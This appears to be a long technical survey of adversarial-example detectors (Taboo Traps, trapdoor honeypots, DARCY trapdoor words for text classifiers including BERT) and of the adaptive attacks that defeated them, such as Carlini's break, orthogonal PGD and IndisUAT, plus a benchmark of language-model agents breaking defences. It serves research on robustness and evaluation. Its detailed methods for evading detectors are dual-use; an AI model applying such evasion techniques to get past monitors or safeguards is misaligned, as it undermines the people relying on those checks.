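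To show that different keys work, Shumailov and colleagues trained LeNet5 with three kinds of taboo, all with an FPR under 1%:

| Permitted activations | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | PGD, ε = 0.07 | DeepFool, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a percentile threshold, all layers | 94% | 94% | 1% |
| Above 0 and up to 1, first layer only | 97% | 92% | 12% |
| 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, all layers | 98% | 61% | 6% |

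The choice of taboo affects how many attacks are caught, whereas a good cipher is about equally strong whichever key its user picks. If the first taboo leaked and the owner switched to the third, the detector would catch 61% of PGD attacks instead of 94%. Results also differ between tests of the same kind of taboo. A percentile threshold on LeNet5 caught 63% of PGD examples in the main experiment and 94% in this one, perhaps because the training or the attack's settings differed.

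Sitatapatra uses polynomials as keys. The owner picks a polynomial f and a limit t, and retraining penalises every activation x where f(x) exceeds t. This penalty grows with f(x), unlike the bare count, so gradient-based training can use it. A second component, the guard, rescales the channels in each layer using random constants derived from the key. The two components together add 0.6% to 7.5% to the model's computation.

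Different polynomials can forbid almost the same activations. The layers never output negative numbers, so the key 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 permits activations from 0 to about 0.28, and the key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 permits activations from 0 to about 0.22. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues found that attacks built on a model with the second key transferred almost fully to a model with the first, although detection rates stayed fairly high. There are therefore far fewer usefully different keys than polynomials.

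In the main test, the attacker built examples on a model with the key 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and used them on a model with the key 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, which permits activations up to about 10.9. The second model responded as follows:

| Attack | M-CifarNet: correct | M-CifarNet: flagged | ResNet18: correct | ResNet18: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 39% | 1.9% | 59% | 1.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 93% |
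| PGD, 50 steps | 42% | 1.8% | 61% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 76% | 1.3% | 77% | 7.6% |
| CW | 11% | 67% | 21% | 96% |

On ResNet18, the detector caught over 95% of adversarial examples from only one of these attacks, CW, although Shumailov, Gao and colleagues write that they can detect over 95% of all adversarial examples on that network. With PGD, more than half of the images fooled the second M-CifarNet without setting off the alarm, even though the attacker had the wrong key.

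Compared with ordinary models trained from different random starts, keyed M-CifarNet models were more accurate on transferred DeepFool images (76% against 27%). Keyed ResNet18 models were less accurate (77% against 88%), though the attack on the keyed model also made larger changes to the images.

Keys can also help trace an attack to the device on which someone developed it. A classifier trained on 5,000 adversarial images was tested on 10,000 others to see whether it could identify the key of the model used to generate each one. When the images came from FGSM alone, 90% of its predictions of two clearly different keys were correct. With DeepFool and CW added, over 80% of its predictions of these keys were still correct, but it identified fewer than 30% of the images that came from them.

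### What a key protects once the attacker has the weights

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that a defence may rely on a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker with query access cannot extract any information about it.

Taboos only partly meet the first condition, because changing the key means retraining the model and updating the devices that use it. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues think it is practical to give each bank that buys a security camera its own key, and perhaps to use several dozen keys for a mass-market product, but not to give every cheap device its own key.

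The second condition is harder to meet. The device needs the thresholds or polynomials to check its own activations, so an attacker who copies everything on it also gets the key. Keeping the key in separate, protected hardware would help only if the key could not be worked out from the weights, and it probably can. The owner has trained the model to keep its activations on ordinary inputs within the permitted range, so an attacker can find that range by running ordinary images through the model. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) uses activation ranges in much the same way to detect anomalies with an already trained model.

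The attacker doesn't need the exact threshold. If the threshold is 2.0 and the highest activation on 1,000 ordinary images is 1.97, the attacker can search for an adversarial image that keeps the layer's activations below 1.97. Gaps in the permitted range would show up as values that ordinary images almost never produce. Such a search is a joint attack on the classifier and the detector, and keeping the key secret does little to prevent it.

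An attacker without the weights can submit inputs and watch which ones the system refuses. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may work out the taboo this way, and propose changing the key in response. The follow-up paper also concedes that anyone with access to a Sitatapatra device can build adversarial examples for it with standard optimisation methods.

The key can still protect other devices. Someone who buys a home security camera can build attacks on it, but those attacks may fail on a bank's camera with a different key. This protection is useful if the keys differ enough, though the PGD results show that it is far from complete. Anderson (2021) also points out in *Security Engineering and Machine Learning* that alarms embedded in training are no help against an adversary who can reach the training pipeline.

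Other keyed defences have similar limits. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes that the attacker knows the whole design but not the key, and explicitly excludes attackers who have both. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combines four models with separate keys. The ensemble stayed accurate under attack when one key leaked, whereas a model with a single key lost much of its accuracy when that key leaked. *SpanKey* (2026), a system for controlling access to a model, considers an attacker who has the weights but not the secret, describes how that attacker could bypass the system, and claims no cryptographic guarantee.

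A designer can also keep the secret out of the weights. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) converts each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, and a secret bit determines whether it rounds up or down. A pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, and then either 37 or 41. The detector compares the rounded image's position among reference images with the position that the classifier's features give it. Because the classifier never trains on the secret bits, its weights contain no information about them, but an attacker who copies the whole detector still gets both the weights and the bits.

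## Trapdoors: planted weaknesses that attract attacks

A Taboo Trap works only if an attack happens to push an activation into the forbidden range, and small changes to the input often don't. Shan and colleagues tried to control where attacks end up. They plant a weakness in the model, called a trapdoor, that is easier to find than its natural ones. They then record the activations it causes and flag any input that causes similar activations. Security engineers call this kind of bait a honeypot.

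Trapdoors rely on how attackers search. Someone who wants a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign changes the pixels step by step, each time lowering the model's error for the answer "speed limit". The search tends to end at an easily reached image with low error, and a trapdoor creates such images near every input.

### Planting a trapdoor and recognising it

The technique comes from backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger through the training data. Here, the owner plants one in their own model. To protect one class, y_t, against attacks that aim for it, the owner follows these steps:

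1. Choose a pattern δ and a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image. The mask is 0 outside the pattern and a small number κ inside it, usually 0.1.
2. Blend the pattern into randomly chosen training images and label the results y_t. Each number in the image becomes x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ.
3. Train the model on clean and marked images together, minimising ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ)). Here ℓ is the classification error, F is the model, y is the true class and x + Δ is the marked copy of x.
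4. Run many marked images through the trained model and average their activations g in the layer just before the output. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S.
5. When the model assigns a new input to y_t, compute the cosine similarity cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖), and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

Suppose the pattern is a black square and κ is 0.1. A pixel with a value of 200 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, so the square looks like a faint shadow. Suppose the layer has only three units and marked images produce average activations of (2, 0, 6), which is the signature. A clean image of the protected class produces (6, 3, 2). Its similarity to the signature is (12 + 0 + 12) / (6.32 × 7) = 0.54. An attacker's image produces (3, 1, 9), with a similarity of 60 / (6.32 × 9.54) = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags only the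 attacker's image. Doubling all three activations would not help the attacker, because cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Shan and colleagues used a 6 × 6 square in the corner of the image to protect a single class. To protect every class, they gave each its own trapdoor, made of five small squares in random positions, so a face-recognition model with 1,283 people received 1,283 trapdoors. Accuracy fell only slightly. The largest drop was from 97.3% to 96.3%, for a model that recognises traffic signs, while a CIFAR-10 model fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. Two of the four models needed 30 passes over the training data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes.

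### What the theorems prove

The paper includes two theorems about trapdoors. It calls a trapdoor μ-effective if adding it to any input outside the protected class y_t makes the model answer y_t with probability at least 1 − μ.

Theorem 1 assumes that the trapdoor is μ-effective and that the attacker's image A(x) produces nearly the same activations as the marked image x + Δ, so that cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ for some σ close to 1. Under these assumptions, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

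Theorem 2 covers an attacker whose images come from a different source than the ones the owner used to plant the trapdoor. It assumes that the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is at most ρ. The attack then succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ). If μ is 0.03 and ρ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. This gives the owner a reason to plant the trapdoor using many varied images.

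Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will fool the model. A no-miss guarantee needs the converse, that every change within ε that fools the model also resembles the trapdoor. The theorems don't rule out natural weaknesses elsewhere, and a search that ends at one of those produces an adversarial example that the detector misses. They also assume that the attacker's search ended near the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments for that.

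The proof of Theorem 1 also has a gap. It assumes that the two sets of activations are almost equal if their cosine similarity is close to 1. But (1, 0, 3) and (10, 0, 30) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so the proof needs a further assumption about the vectors' lengths.

### Detection rates against unaware attackers

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, the GTSRB collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and YouTube Face, the collection with 1,283 people. Besides CW, PGD and FGSM, the attacks included ElasticNet, a relative of CW, and two methods for models whose gradients are hard to use. BPDA replaces the awkward part of a model with a smooth approximation, and SPSA estimates the gradient from small random steps. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong class, and the attacker knew nothing about the trapdoors. With every class protected and an FPR of 5%, the detector had these TPRs:

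| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | YouTube Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.1% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |
| CW | 96.8% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| ElasticNet | 98.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| BPDA | 100% | 99.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 96.3% |

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, the lowest true positive rate was 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, trapdoors caught an average of 97% of attacks, compared with 78% for feature squeezing at the same FPR and 93% for MagNet at an FPR of 7.4%.

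A comparison with ordinary models suggests that the trapdoors redirected the attacks. In the trapdoored traffic-sign model, adversarial images were much more similar to the signature than clean images were, whereas in a model without trapdoors, the similarity scores did not separate the two groups.

Trapdoors also worked well against attacks that required a large margin for the wrong class. When Shan and colleagues raised the CW attack's confidence setting from 0 to 100, the trapdoor detector's TPR stayed between 97% and 100%. LID, a detector that estimates the local dimensionality of a model's activations, fell below 2% at a setting of 50. The researchers suggest that a high-confidence search is less likely to stop at a minor weakness and more likely to follow the strong shortcut the trapdoor provides.

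### Attempts to remove the trapdoors

An attacker who suspects that a model contains trapdoors could try to get rid of them, attack the cleaned copy, and use the resulting images on the original. Shan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, and none worked well:

- **Pruning.** Removing units that seemed redundant cut the model's accuracy by more than 32 percentage points. Attacks built on the pruned copy succeeded against the original less than 5% of the time.
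- **Searching for backdoors.** Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for classes with unusual shortcuts, found none of the trapdoors when every class had one. Its designers had already warned that it fails when more than 36% of classes contain a backdoor.
- **Training a substitute.** An attacker can query the model and train a copy on its answers. The copy inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught over 95% of the attacks built on it, at an FPR of 5%.
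- **Unlearning.** An attacker who knew the exact trapdoor retrained the model to ignore it. The detector then recognised only 7% of the attacks built on the cleaned traffic-sign model, but at most 6.7% of such attacks fooled the original model.
- **Starting from the clean model.** Even with the model as it was before the owner planted the trapdoors, at most 3% of attacks transferred.

The low transfer rates are somewhat surprising, since adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data. However, an attack counted as transferring only if it produced one particular wrong class. An attacker who would accept any wrong class would probably succeed more often.

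All of these attackers avoid the trapdoors by working on a different model. Someone who has the trapdoored model's weights can instead attack it directly and look for an adversarial image whose activations don't match the signature.

### Carlini's partial break

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, did this using code that Shan and colleagues had given him before publication. He kept to their ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255. He says the lowest AUC they had reported against any earlier attack was 0.97.

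Carlini's first attack searched for a change that would fool the classifier while also lowering the similarity to the signature. After 100 steps per image, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried an attack with the same formula, and Carlini could not explain why his worked and theirs had failed. He then refined the search so that progress on one goal did not undo progress on the other. This lowered the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at an FPR of 10%.

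Adversarial images now almost always resembled the trapdoor less than clean ones did. The owner could also flag images with unusually low similarity, but the attacker could then presumably aim for a typical similarity instead of the lowest possible one.

The attacker didn't need to know the signature either. The defence relies on ordinary attacks ending near the trapdoor, so an attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images, average the resulting activations, and use that average as an approximation of the signature. The more reliably a trapdoor attracts attacks, the better this approximation should be.

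Carlini also has a more general argument against relying on one signature. Suppose an attacker finds two adversarial versions of the same image whose activations are at right angles to each other, and submits one of them at random. Carlini argues that the detector's TPR can't be above 50% in this case. This is true only if the detection threshold is above about 0.71, a condition he doesn't mention. With a lower threshold, a signature halfway between the two activations would match both, because its similarity to each is about 0.71.

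Breaking the defence took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to the final result. Carlini calls the attacks simple modifications of well-known methods. He thinks researchers learn little from a defence that ordinary gradient descent can break, except that one particular idea doesn't work.

### The amended defence and later attacks

Shan and colleagues reported the problem in the final version of their paper, along with two changes to the defence. The detector now compares only a random sample of activations, which the owner can easily change, so an attacker doesn't know which ones it will compare. The owner can also plant several trapdoors for each class, which means an attacker has to avoid more than one signature.

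The defender can sample units at random because the signature doesn't depend on any particular ones. In the traffic-sign model, about 900 activations from any layers except the first two were enough to catch over 96% of attacks by people who didn't know about the trapdoors.

They tested the changes on MNIST with two attacks they developed with Carlini. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker knows the trapdoor and can compute the activations it causes in any layer. In the trapdoor vault attack, the attacker has to estimate the signatures from ordinary adversarial examples, clustering the examples when there are several trapdoors. They ran both attacks for 10,000 steps, which they considered a reasonable amount of computation for an attacker.

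Without random sampling, the oracle attack fooled the model and escaped detection almost 90% of the time. When the detector used a random 5% of activations, its success rate fell to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference to the oracle attack, but combining them with 5% sampling brought the vault attack's success rate below 40%.

These results are an improvement, but the model is still very vulnerable, especially to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Each success rate is based on only 50 attacks, ten on each of five models. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say much more work is needed. Carlini's paper does not analyse the amended defence.

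Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked the defence again on CIFAR-10. They used the pretrained models its designers had released, converted to a different software library. Their attack, a more general version of Carlini's, succeeded 100% of the time at an FPR of 5%, whereas they give the originally reported success rate as 2%. It reached 100% at both ε = 8/255 and ε = 0.01, which is less than a third of that budget. The defence's designers confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their detector.

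Bryniarski and colleagues don't make fully clear which version of the defence they defeated. They describe random sampling of activations as part of it, but don't say whether sampling was on during the attack, and they don't mention planting several trapdoors per class. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against the released models, but it doesn't clearly show how well the full amended defence would do.

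Their figures for an FPR of 50% are inconsistent too. The text gives a success rate above 99.9%, while the results table gives 93% at ε = 0.01 and 92% at ε = 8/255. The difference hardly matters in practice, since no owner could use a detector that rejects half of all clean images.

An attacker can also succeed by imitating clean images instead of just avoiding the trapdoor. *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that moves an image's activations towards the average for clean images of the target class, and away from those of adversarial examples that the attacker made earlier to probe the defence. The attack also constrains the activations to the range that clean images produce. He and colleagues report that this black-box attack got past several configurations and variants of the trapdoor defence. Choosing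 a different signature would not necessarily stop it, because the adversarial images have activations like those of clean images of the target class.

### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

Researchers have since used trapdoors beyond image classifiers. Trapdoors can mislead model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct private training data from a model, because the search may recover the planted trigger instead. The main example for text is DARCY, a defence against universal triggers introduced in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020).

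A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a classifier's answer on almost any text. For example, adding "zoning zoombie" to "this movie is awesome" changed the classifier's verdict from positive to negative. The size of the attack is measured in added words rather than in distance between pixel values. On a collection of movie reviews, two-word triggers reduced one classifier's accuracy to below 2%. The attacker needs to find the phrase only once and can then add it to many texts with little effort.

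DARCY plants trapdoor words that should attract an attacker's search for trigger phrases. To protect the "positive" label, the owner might choose the words "queen gambit", add them to negative reviews, label those reviews positive, and train the classifier on them along with the normal data. The owner then trains a second network to tell from the output of the classifier's last layer whether a text contains a trigger. Checking texts for "queen gambit" would not be enough, because the attacker's search may find similar words instead.

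Shan and colleagues chose their image patterns at random, but DARCY searches for words that move a text's activations far from the other classes. It keeps the trapdoors for one label close together in meaning and those for different labels apart, which reduces the risk that trapdoors for different labels interfere with each other.

Against attackers who didn't know about the trapdoors, DARCY had an AUC of 0.99 in most tests and an average FPR below 1%. Le and colleagues then made the attacker skip the 20 most promising words at each step, since those were likely to lead to a trapdoor. The TPR now depended heavily on how many trapdoors protected each label. They tested a recurrent network (RNN), which reads text word by word, and BERT, a transformer language model:

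| Dataset | RNN, 1 trapdoor | RNN, 5 trapdoors | BERT, 1 trapdoor | BERT, 5 trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 50.4% | 87.6% | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| Subjectivity | 43.9% | 87.9% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 39.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 89.4% |
| AG News | 88.4% | 99.8% | 40.7% | 94.0% |

With five trapdoors, the false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 9.3%. The one-trapdoor detector that scored 88.4% on AG News was useless because its false positive rate was 80.4%.

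Some of this performance may be possible without trapdoors. Le and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the owner attacks their own model several times and trains a detector on the triggers found. For BERT on Movie Reviews, this method caught 95.2% of attacks, compared with 85.3% for DARCY with five trapdoors, at almost the same false positive rate. But for the RNN on Sentiment Treebank, it caught only 35.9%, compared with 89.4% for DARCY.

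More trapdoors also helped against an attacker who knew they existed and trained a substitute detector to practise on. The average TPR fell almost to zero with one trapdoor per label, but was above 98% with ten or more. The attacker's searches kept finding the same few trapdoors and missed most of the others. When the attacker had the real detector, however, the TPR dropped substantially regardless of the number of trapdoors.

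Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, built a stronger attack called IndisUAT, which applies the idea of imitating clean inputs to text. It tries many candidate trigger words and keeps only those that leave the detector's output close to its output on clean texts. From these, it picks the trigger that increases the classifier's error most. With five trapdoors protecting a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, the results were as follows:

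| Dataset | TPR, ordinary trigger | TPR, IndisUAT | FPR, IndisUAT test | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under IndisUAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 99.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 75.5% | 0.7% |
| Subjectivity | 99.8% | 9.2% | 10.1% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 100% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 76.5% | 2.0% |
| AG News | 100% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 84.8% | 33.2% |

DARCY flagged clean texts more often than it flagged attacks on three of the four datasets. It did somewhat better with the RNN, catching between 29% and 54% of attacks, but on the dataset where it caught the most, it also flagged 51% of clean texts.

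Peng and colleagues describe IndisUAT as a black-box attack, but its search uses the detector's output for every candidate trigger. The attacker must therefore at least be able to query the detector, so this test is closer to Le and colleagues' tests with access to the detector than to their tests with a substitute.

Peng and colleagues found that the accuracy of the protected models fell sharply as the number of trapdoors grew. With 50 trapdoors, the convolutional network's accuracy dropped by almost 35%. This makes it hard to strengthen the defence by adding trapdoors. Le and colleagues had suggested that 30 per label would make it robust even against an attacker who used a substitute detector and also skipped the most promising words.

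## Attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together

The attacks that defeated trapdoors served two goals at once, and so must any attack by someone who knows about a detector. The altered input has to meet three conditions:

- It stays within the budget.
- The model gives it a wrong answer.
- It looks clean to the detector.

PGD keeps the image within the budget, so without a detector the attacker only has to make the model's error as high as possible. With a detector, the attacker must also avoid detection, and the two goals often conflict because changes that raise the model's error may also make the image easier to detect.

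### Why a weighted sum often fails

The obvious approach is to add the two goals together and minimise the total:

classifier loss + λ · suspicion score.

The loss is low when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to passing the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues explain why this attack often fails. The search can keep lowering the suspicion score of an image that already passes the detector, while the model still classifies the image correctly. They call this "perturbation waste" because it uses the allowed perturbation on a goal the attacker has already reached. The attacker also doesn't know the right λ in advance, and a value that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

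Suppose an image has only two numbers, so that every change to it is a point (u, v) in the plane. The clean image is at (0, 0), and the attacker's budget of 1 limits changes to a circle of radius 1 around it. The model is wrong when u is above 0.6, and the detector flags any change whose suspicion score, u − v, is above 0.4. The change (0.7, 0.4) is within the budget because its length is 0.81, fools the model because u is 0.7, and avoids detection because its suspicion score is 0.3.

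A weighted sum finds such a point only if the attacker chooses a suitable λ. If the attacker maximises u − λ(u − v) with λ = 0.2, the search ends at (0.97, 0.24). The model misclassifies the image, but the suspicion score is 0.73, so the detector flags it. With λ = 0.8, the search ends at (0.24, 0.97). The suspicion score is −0.73, far lower than needed to evade the detector, but the model still classifies the image correctly. Only values between about 0.35 and 0.57 work. Real classifiers and detectors have curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions, so the workable range differs from image to image.

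Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack works only on a goal it hasn't yet reached. It needs no λ, but it can undo its own progress. In the picture, the most direct way to lower suspicion is to move up and to the left, which takes the image back towards the region where the model classifies it correctly.

The orthogonal attack changes the input in a direction that advances one goal, fooling the classifier or evading the detector, while leaving the other roughly unaffected. In the picture, that direction is diagonally up and to the right. At (0.61, 0.61), the model misclassifies the input and the suspicion score is still zero.

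Besides trapdoors, they attacked three detectors. One was DLA, the "alarm model" that reads dense-layer activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the model's predictions with those of a second model that first applies a learned transformation to the image. The third borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and examines statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. These are the shares of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen wrong class without being flagged, at an FPR of 5%:

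| Detector | Designers' own tests | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | at most 13% | 37% | 83% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | not run | 100% |

The selective attack did much better than the orthogonal one on DLA, so it isn't always worth moving more slowly to protect progress on the other goal. Sperl and colleagues had reported that informed attackers could not easily bypass DLA, but they later confirmed that these images bypassed it.

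The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues didn't test the detector as published. They replaced its ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics, and showed that those statistics don't reliably reveal an attack.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Two earlier evaluations, now mainly of historical interest, established that a detector needs to be tested against attackers who know about it. In the first, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used the CW attack to look for the smallest change that worked, with no fixed limit on its size, and measured how much larger that change had to be when a detector was present.

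Three detectors used a neural network trained on attacked images. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most. Two compared the statistical distributions of clean and adversarial inputs, and two checked whether the answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
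|---|---|---|
| Model with an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Change about 10% larger on MNIST |
| Separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Change about 10% larger on MNIST |
| Network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 28% | Change 34% larger |
| PCA of the image | Worked on MNIST only | Broken |
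| Model that uses only the main PCA components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, at an FPR of 37% | Already failed |
| Statistical test on a set of images | Failed | Already failed |
| Density of last-layer activations | Worked on MNIST only | Change 86% larger on MNIST |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off units | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Change about 5 times larger on CIFAR-10 |
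| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Change no larger |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, partly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but did far worse against CW.

The image-PCA detector had a different problem in that it relied on the blank borders of MNIST images. The digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks make some of them slightly brighter. These brighter pixels made adversarial images differ from natural ones in the less important PCA components. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

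Density estimation also failed on CIFAR-10. The method relies on an adversarial image's activations being less typical of the class the model chose, but for 80% of the images they were more typical than the original image's.

The dropout detector was the hardest to fool. Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of adversarial images. They then changed the attack's loss function to seek images that many copies of the network, each with different units randomly dropped, would all misclassify in the same way. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. Anyone who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly strong.

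Dropout forced attackers to make a larger change to the image, but the change was still hard to see. On CIFAR-10 its ℓ2 length was 1.1, less than the 1.74 that results from shifting every pixel value by 8/255. A fivefold increase would still matter against an attacker who can make only very small changes, and Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detection methods that they hadn't completely broken.

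Attackers also did not need access to the exact detector. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a model with the extra "adversarial" class on each half, and attacked one of the two models. The resulting images fooled the other model 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed on undefended models.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images. The differences that detector designers had measured were specific to particular attacks or datasets. Such a property may still exist, but a difference found in PGD or FGSM images is weak evidence about images from an attack designed to remove that difference.

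### Why designers' own tests missed the breaks

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test defences against informed attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several detectors. The designers had run adaptive tests on nearly all thirteen, but Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack on every one, using only known techniques.

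They blame the way designers ran the tests. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others combined so many goals that the search couldn't meet them all, stopped the search too early, or maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

One of the detectors, from 2019, added random noise to an image and flagged it if the scores for the different classes shifted too much. PGD images stood out because the model was unusually confident about them, and CW images because they lay unusually close to a class boundary. The designers tried an attack that resisted noise, but the model's confidence in the resulting images was still abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 71%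 to 17%, and to zero once the attack also accounted for the noise.

A second detector combined a noise test with a count of the steps needed to change the model's answer. Unlike A²D, it flagged images that took too many steps. This was meant to catch attackers who passed the noise test by pushing images far past the decision boundary. The designers tested the detector with an adaptive attack that added four goals together and made little attempt to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images that were stable under noise but still near a boundary. Their attack made the model misclassify every CIFAR-10 image without the detector flagging any.

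Later detectors that rely on noise or step counts, such as PASA and A²D, may also be vulnerable, because an attacker can control both an input's sensitivity to noise and its distance from a boundary. These results don't show that the same attacks would work on them, since each detector uses its signals differently.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody could automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language models to break published defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the research defences. These results date from March 2025. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the share is probably higher now.

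### Training detectors on joint attacks

A natural response is to train the detector on the attacks that would otherwise fool it. One of the thirteen defences did something similar, training a separate detector for each class on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, but then noticed that the designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it only needed to fool the one for the class the model had chosen.

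Correcting this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. The accuracy of a second version, which used the detectors themselves as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%. This was worse than ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, but far better than most other detectors, which had fallen to zero.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much better results. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second network to label each image clean or adversarial. They first train this detector on PGD images, then repeatedly run Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack against the classifier and detector together and train the detector to recognise the images it produces.

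They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a fairly large budget of ε = 16/255. The attack success rates are again measured at an FPR of 5%, and all figures are averages over the six designs:

| Dataset | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
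| ImageNet (50 classes) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before this retraining, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Retraining greatly improved detection of the orthogonal attack, and the improvement carried over to the selective attack, which the detectors hadn't seen in training.

But another result from Lapid and colleagues suggests that their attack was weaker than it should have been. When they reduced the budget, attacks generally succeeded more often, with success rates as high as 17%. They take this to mean that the detectors handle large changes better. But an attacker with a larger budget can still make any change allowed under a smaller one, so a well-run attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. The near-zero success rates at 16/255 therefore probably underestimate what an attacker could do.

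They also found that the search soon stopped making progress against the retrained detectors, which they took as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the search got stuck. Several of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had seemed strong because the attacks used to test them had got stuck.

A newer detector based on a similar idea did much worse when its own designers attacked it. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, to give the correct class for images designed to fool both networks. The system refuses an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the original classifier chose.

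They allowed changes of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 3.0 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ figures are for PGD, the attack used in training, and the ℓ2 figures are for a CW-style attack that the verifier hadn't seen:

| Dataset | TPR at 1% FPR, ℓ∞ | TPR at 5% FPR, ℓ∞ | TPR at 5% FPR, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 39% | 3% |
| SVHN | 25% | 42% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 47% | 62% |

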